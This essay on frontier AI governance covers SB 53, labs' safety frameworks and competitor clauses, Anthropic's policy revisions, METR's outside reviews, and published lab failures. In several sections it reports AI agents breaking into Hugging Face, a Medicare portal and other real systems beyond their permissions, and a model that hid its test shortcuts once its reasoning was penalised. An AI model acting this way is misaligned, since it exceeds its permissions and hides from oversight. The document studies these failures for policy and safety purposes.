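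Legislators also gained a starting point. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that nobody yet knows which detailed rules would work. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own practices but requires them to disclose evidence that governments can check and use when writing later laws. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), also favors starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

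This argument depends on someone verifying the disclosures. Otherwise, the law will mostly produce more documents. California may also go beyond requiring disclosure. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes a new bill that would slow AI development.

### Checking companies against their own rules

Under SB 53, a company that violates its own safety framework now risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The best-known compliance checks so far have come from the Midas Project, whose findings are allegations rather than rulings.

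In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's safety framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, which the Midas Project said should have triggered protections against the model itself misbehaving. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

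The September complaint was simpler. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of the four categories. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that, since publishing that promise in May, OpenAI had not assigned tiers to any of its major models, including GPT-6 Astra. It had assessed them under its older framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not assess loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it was complying with the law.

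Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hack by OpenAI's AI agents. The law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called that gap a mistake.

The two disputes show why a framework's wording matters more than its existence. Checking whether a model's published safety report contains four risk tiers takes much less expertise than interpreting OpenAI's conditions for extra safeguards, whose meaning outsiders could debate indefinitely.

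## Safety commitments that depend on what competitors do

AI developers that copy one another can lower their safeguards together as well as raise them. If one company drops a safeguard and nothing bad happens, its rivals may conclude that they never needed the safeguard either. Or they may still believe in it but feel unable to keep it while a competitor saves the time and money. To allow for this pressure, several developers have included clauses in their safety frameworks that let them relax their own rules if a rival's are weaker.

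### Clauses about weaker rivals

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a narrow exception of this kind. It applied only in an "extreme emergency", a phrase Williams and Freund quote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the research organization GovAI. For example, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it.

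The second version, in October 2024, made it much easier for Anthropic to relax its safeguards. It could now do so if another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic promised to urge the US government to regulate if that happened. The 2024 exception could cover ordinary competition with a less careful company, whereas the 2023 one was for stopping a catastrophe.

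OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it might lower its requirements if it confirmed that another developer had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Under this clause, the least careful developer's safeguards would therefore set the lower limit for OpenAI's.

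Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was less specific. The company said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework instead included the comparison in its definition of critical risk. A model met that definition only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold if a rival had an equally capable one.

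Clauses like these rely on marginal risk, which is how much danger one company's model adds to what already exists. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and a terrorist group with access to any one of them has a 10% chance of building a biological weapon. Withdrawing one model would not reduce that chance, because the group could use another. Each company can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing, although withdrawing all five would remove the danger.

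### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, it dropped that language and the pause it implied. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all showed restraint but each may lose by doing so alone. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

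Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would prompt other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time slower laboratory studies finished. Anthropic also doubted that any company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that nobody could yet protect a model's weights from a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

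The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves is only among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

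Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was still the current version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. An appendix sets out three promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads with a "highly capable" model | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
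| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that each can make that case | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying as needed |
| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard | Strong evidence of this, and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two promises apply only to highly capable models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that the pace itself must increase, so a model would not qualify if AI tools were doing much of the research but only offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

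None of the three promises requires Anthropic to delay when it is in a close race with even one careless rival, which is the situation it said it was preparing for. Since April, the policy has stated that the company may also pause in other situations, and in the current version Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" doing so. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report that explains the decision.

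### Two reasons to follow a rival

A developer that drops a safeguard after its rivals do may be in an information cascade or a collective action problem, depending on its payoffs. The table below uses invented numbers for a developer deciding whether to keep a safeguard that delays each new model by three months.

| Situation | Payoff from keeping the safeguard | Payoff from dropping it |
|---|---|---|
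| Cascade: the safeguard works | 1 | 0 |
| Cascade: the safeguard does not work | −1 | 0 |
| Collective action: the rival keeps it | 3 | 2 |
| Collective action: the rival drops it | 0 | 1 |

In the cascade, the developer's payoff depends on whether the safeguard works, and it watches its rivals only to learn whether it does. If private tests are right 70% of the time, as in the invoice software example, then after two companies drop the safeguard, the next one drops it too, whatever its own test found. But if somebody then publishes a positive test that is right 95% of the time, the chance that the safeguard works rises from 25% to at least 73%, so the company keeps the safeguard even if its own test was negative.

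In the collective action problem, both companies already know that the safeguard works. If the rival drops it, a company that keeps it loses customers, and the public is still exposed to the rival's model. Neither company would learn anything new from another study confirming that it works. Evidence could help indirectly, for example by persuading a government to require the safeguard, which was part of what Anthropic had hoped for.

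A company with the payoffs in the table should keep the safeguard if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Information about the rival's conduct can therefore help even when information about the safeguard cannot.

But suppose a company that dropped the safeguard while its rival kept it would win enough customers to raise its payoff from 2 to 4. It would then do better by dropping the safeguard whatever the rival did, so proof that the rival had kept it would make no difference. In this example, the company would keep the safeguard only if dropping it carried a penalty of more than 1. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is believable only if its payoffs are closer to those in the table, or if the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough.

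Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that safeguards can also attract business and staff, and calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If the rewards are large enough, a company might do better by keeping a safeguard even when its rivals drop it.

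Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the benefits of Anthropic competing at the frontier outweigh the harms. Competing there pulls rivals towards better safeguards, but it also encourages them to build superintelligence faster, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safeguards badly inadequate. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. A rival that hears this praise could overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits and copy a safeguard based on poor evidence, though the result might still be good.

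### Lost trust and a mixed judgement

Many people had taken the old policy as a binding promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expected some of them to be upset. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, he argues that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but concedes that readers could easily think the company was binding itself.

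Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, and they criticize the company for not correcting the impression earlier. They also see a practical loss, because breaking a promise to pause attracts scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, while keeping it sends a credible signal that the danger is serious. They expect much less reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptably high and explains why it is going ahead anyway.

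Their view of the new policy nevertheless improved as they studied it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If the company had kept the promise and then used the exception for competitors, it would have had an incentive to argue that its model added little risk. They preferred an open admission of the company's limits, along with its new risk reports and published safety goals. Anthropic had also kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones.

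This defence is strongest for safeguards that a single company cannot provide, and weaker for those that Anthropic could adopt whatever its rivals did. Williams and Freund suggest some of the latter, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They also argue that a company which blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's November essay partly does this by proposing legislation that would include required risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of development.

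### What developers did afterwards

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zhu compared safety frameworks and found many weakened commitments, but some of them were Anthropic's own, and the count doesn't show why the other commitments changed. Microsoft attributed its less frequent reviews to regulation, while Meta added dozens of commitments in 2026. So far there is little sign that Anthropic's change started a general retreat, although a company that followed it might not say so.

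OpenAI strengthened some safeguards after its own failures. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that in August the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. An unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, so the framework's clause on competitors may change. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of advanced training.

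The evidence on OpenAI's staffing is less clear. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic then slowed down as well, although it had dropped its promise to pause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. It also planned to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve later ones. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

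Anthropic's delay of its next model is mild evidence against the fear that it would never slow down without a binding promise. But *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026), quoting TechCrunch, gives the length of the delay as at least six weeks, which is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause. Both companies acknowledge that they lose ground to competitors when they delay. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors may not have expected the delay to hurt the company much.

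OpenAI's earlier delay may have reduced what Anthropic stood to lose by delaying, as the table of payoffs suggests. But both companies may have been responding to the same growing concern about their most capable models, in which case neither was following the other.

### Checking a rival's safeguards

A company that would keep a safeguard if its rival kept it too still has to find out what the rival is doing. The rival's word is weak evidence, because a company that secretly drops the safeguard has a reason to claim that it is keeping it. With the payoffs in the table, that company gets 2 if the other company keeps the safeguard and only 1 if the other drops it too.

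An inspection can provide better evidence. Suppose a company thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is keeping the safeguard, and an outside inspector would pass 90% of companies that keep it and 20% of those that don't. If the rival passes, the company's estimate rises to 75%, which is above the 50% it needs, so it keeps the safeguard too.

It is harder to tell whether a promise applies when it depends on every competitor. If Anthropic had five such rivals and was 90% sure of each one's safeguards, independently of the others, it could be only 59% sure of all five. At 80% each, the figure falls to 33%. Anthropic concedes in its appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the three situations applies.

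An accurate description of a safeguard may still omit what a competitor needs to know to decide whether to match it. OpenAI's new monitoring system checks every token its most capable models produce during certain training and use, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. It adds about 20% to the computing required. If the system worked better than Anthropic's own monitoring, Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards might apply. But Anthropic would need to know how often the system missed dangerous behaviour, what it would cost to copy, and which models it covered. Coverage had been the problem at OpenAI, which had underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do and so was not monitoring it.

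Outsiders can also misunderstand a competitor's restraint. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes Anthropic's November decision as a pause in general releases, while Lotz describes it as a delay in training. A rival that wanted to match the decision would need to know which it was, because a company that delays only releases can keep improving its models in private.

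The companies have proposed ways to make such comparisons easier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three are exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees US brokers. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI also called for common measurements and incident reporting. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). A shared measure like this could help companies agree on when a model needs stronger safeguards, but it would not show whether a rival had them.

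Until companies can check one another's safeguards, it matters what they promise to do without that information. Under its second policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and needed evidence that a rival's were weak before lowering them, so a lack of information would have kept them in place. Under its current policy, Anthropic must go beyond its more modest plans only if it has evidence that it is in the lead or that its rivals' safeguards are strong. Without that evidence, it is free to proceed without strong safeguards.

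## Outside reviews and published failures at AI labs

A company that can't inspect its rivals' safeguards may still learn about them from an outside reviewer, or from a rival that publishes its own failures. Both make private evidence public, and in the cascade model even a modest amount of public evidence can change what everyone does next. AI companies have begun to share such evidence, though outsiders often get the conclusions with little of the supporting evidence.

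### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's policy requires it to report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models in use on 15 July. One part deals with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic was mainly concerned that a model with access to the company's internal systems might commit sabotage that made a later catastrophe more likely. It rated this risk as low. In February it had rated the risk "very low", but its models had since broken into other organizations' systems during tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

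Anthropic justified the rating by arguing that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm anyway.

METR published its review of this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version left out. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

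Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The unpublished examples also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

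### What the reasons add to the verdict

Someone who knew only that METR had reviewed the report would have learned almost nothing about the risk. They would have learned more if they also knew that METR agreed with Anthropic, but they could easily have overestimated how much more.

Suppose a reader is 80% confident that the risk is low. She assumes a reviewer would agree with a "low" rating 95% of the time if it was right and 10% of the time if it was wrong. With these invented numbers, METR's agreement should raise her confidence to 97%. But if she reads that the methods might well miss a higher risk, she might decide a reviewer would agree with a wrong rating 60% of the time, and METR's agreement should then raise her confidence to only 86%.

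How long the conclusion holds also depends on the reasons for it. If strong safeguards had kept the risk low, they might have worked for a somewhat more capable model too. Limited capabilities give no such assurance about later models, because Anthropic is trying to make them more capable. A rival that knew only the conclusion might copy Anthropic's monitoring, although METR did not think the monitoring was the main reason the risk was low.

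In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR agreed with the claim, partly because of its own tests of the model, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. That evidence included a survey about how people inside the company used the model, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

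METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report to address some of these problems. So a review can improve the public evidence even when it doesn't change the conclusion.

### More access and more redactions

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the misalignment review, announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require them to remove certain sensitive information.

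For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The misalignment review drew on much less evidence but could be published in full.

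Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It therefore most wanted to keep the evidence from its rivals, who could have learned the most from it. This may have been the right decision, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger. But a rival that wants to know whether its own research is speeding up in the same way has to rely on METR's judgment. Relying on that judgment is harder because, as METR acknowledges, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

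A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer that copied Anthropic's way of measuring progress could miss a similar warning.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and researchers cannot develop good standards if they have to accept one another's judgments without seeing the evidence behind them. On this view, publishing evidence lets outsiders check a particular verdict and also work out what a good review would look like.

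### Two companies test each other's models

A rival lab has the expertise to test a model and little reason to favor the company that made it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Both companies relaxed some of the models' external safeguards so that they wouldn't interfere with the tests.

OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, including o3 and o4-mini, which work through problems step by step before answering.

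| What OpenAI tested | Main result |
|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicts with them | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting attempts to get around safety training | Claude models generally did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding false answers to factual questions | Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more false statements |
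| Scheming, or covertly working against instructions | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Neither company's models were safer on every test. Which models were safer on factual questions depends on whether a false answer or no answer would be worse for the user.

Anthropic's tests found no serious misalignment in any of the models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with dangerous requests. The Claude models were more cautious but often agreed too readily with users.

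OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions. It knew its own models better, and it had developed some of the test conversations by looking for weaknesses in particular models. It replayed these conversations to other models, which might have had different weaknesses that the conversations weren't designed to find. The scenarios were also deliberately difficult, so the failure rates don't measure how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use. Because the companies tested released models, the exercise could not reveal problems in more capable ones they were still developing.

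There is little sign that the exercise changed much at OpenAI. The company said the weaknesses Anthropic had found generally matched its existing research priorities, and it had already released a newer model, GPT-5, by the time it published the results. It did value Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, which covered situations its own tests did not. A second company's tests are useful mainly because they are less likely to share the first company's blind spots.

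Joint testing also depends on both companies' goodwill. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests in a dispute over its terms of use.

### Failures that companies publish themselves

Developers can learn from a rival's mistakes without repeating them. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described an error it made while training a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Google meant to penalize the model for taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without doing the task, but accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning.

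The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer that saw only the first figure might have taken it for an improvement and adopted the penalty on purpose. Google cited the case as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, so the accident supported its existing practice.

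Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing its models' reasoning to pressure from grading. Mowshowitz lists this in *Anthropic Risk Report* among the failures the company disclosed in August. Since two developers had this problem, others have good reason to check their own training. Such problems can also go unnoticed for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blog's commentary, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

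OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Delays this long make disclosure much less useful, because other companies can't check their agents for a problem they don't know about.

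The number of incidents a company reports is hard to interpret without knowing how thoroughly it searched. In July, Anthropic reported that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), while gathering transcripts for METR in August, the company discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

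The prospect of an outside review therefore helped uncover a failure before METR had assessed the transcripts. The rise in Anthropic's count from three to four does not mean that it became less safe, and a company that reports none is not necessarily safer. Customers who judged safety by these counts would reward companies for not looking for failures.

A company's explanation of a failure also affects what its peers can learn. In all four incidents, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a test setup error had connected it to the internet. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's list of complaints that includes this letter and notes that Anthropic later walked it back. Amodei conceded that the company could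 have handled the matter better.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a fuller explanation. It cites as causes not only poor operational security but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A rival that accepted the letter's explanation might only check its network settings, while one that read the fuller account would also examine how its models behave.

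The companies that published failures changed some of their own practices. Anthropic widened its search and tightened its security, and Cotra notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some training after the incidents to improve safety. It is less clear whether any developer changed its practices because of a rival's disclosure, since both companies had their own failures to respond to.

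### How independent the reviewers are

Anthropic selects its own reviewers, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bars reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. It also advises against choosing teams whose revenue and reputation depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A reviewer that earns much of its income from these companies could still qualify. Like auditors of security certificates, a reviewer that needs repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

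The policy requires a full external review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information readers need to assess the risk. Anthropic and its trust decide whether a report meets those conditions, though the trust can also request a review at any time. In a full review, only confidentiality may limit what the reviewer publishes. METR's misalignment review had weaker terms because Anthropic could have vetoed it.

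When a company can veto publication of an outside review, a favourable review can still be good evidence if the reviewers wrote what they thought. But if no review appears, outsiders can't tell whether nobody reviewed the report or the company blocked the result. Reviewers may also soften their criticism to avoid a veto.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic to hold the company to account, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges believes that many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants.

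METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This could be because the risk really was low each time or because METR was reluctant to disagree. METR's sharp criticism of the evidence suggests that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. But that criticism is weaker evidence that METR would publicly call a model too dangerous to use, which would harm Anthropic far more.

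Even a fully independent METR could make the same mistake at several companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If METR's methods miss some kind of misalignment, they may miss it at all four. METR may also be slow to notice what safety frameworks leave out, since it proposed the idea of having them.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has begun discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests would help most with shared errors, because a second reviewer could check the first one's work.

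### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also need employees who will speak openly to them. OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

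The researchers reject OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

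Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorized. A company may have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, even when the recipient is a safety organization. But the dismissals could make other employees more cautious even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An employee who isn't sure what she may tell METR could be fired for guessing wrong, so she may leave out something METR needed to know. METR might then publish a more reassuring review without realizing anything was missing.

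Anthropic's policy includes some protections against this. The company promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and to protect staff from retaliation if they report violations. These measures mainly help people raise concerns inside the company. Before an outside review begins, a company could also agree in writing on what its staff may discuss with the reviewers and who decides in doubtful cases.
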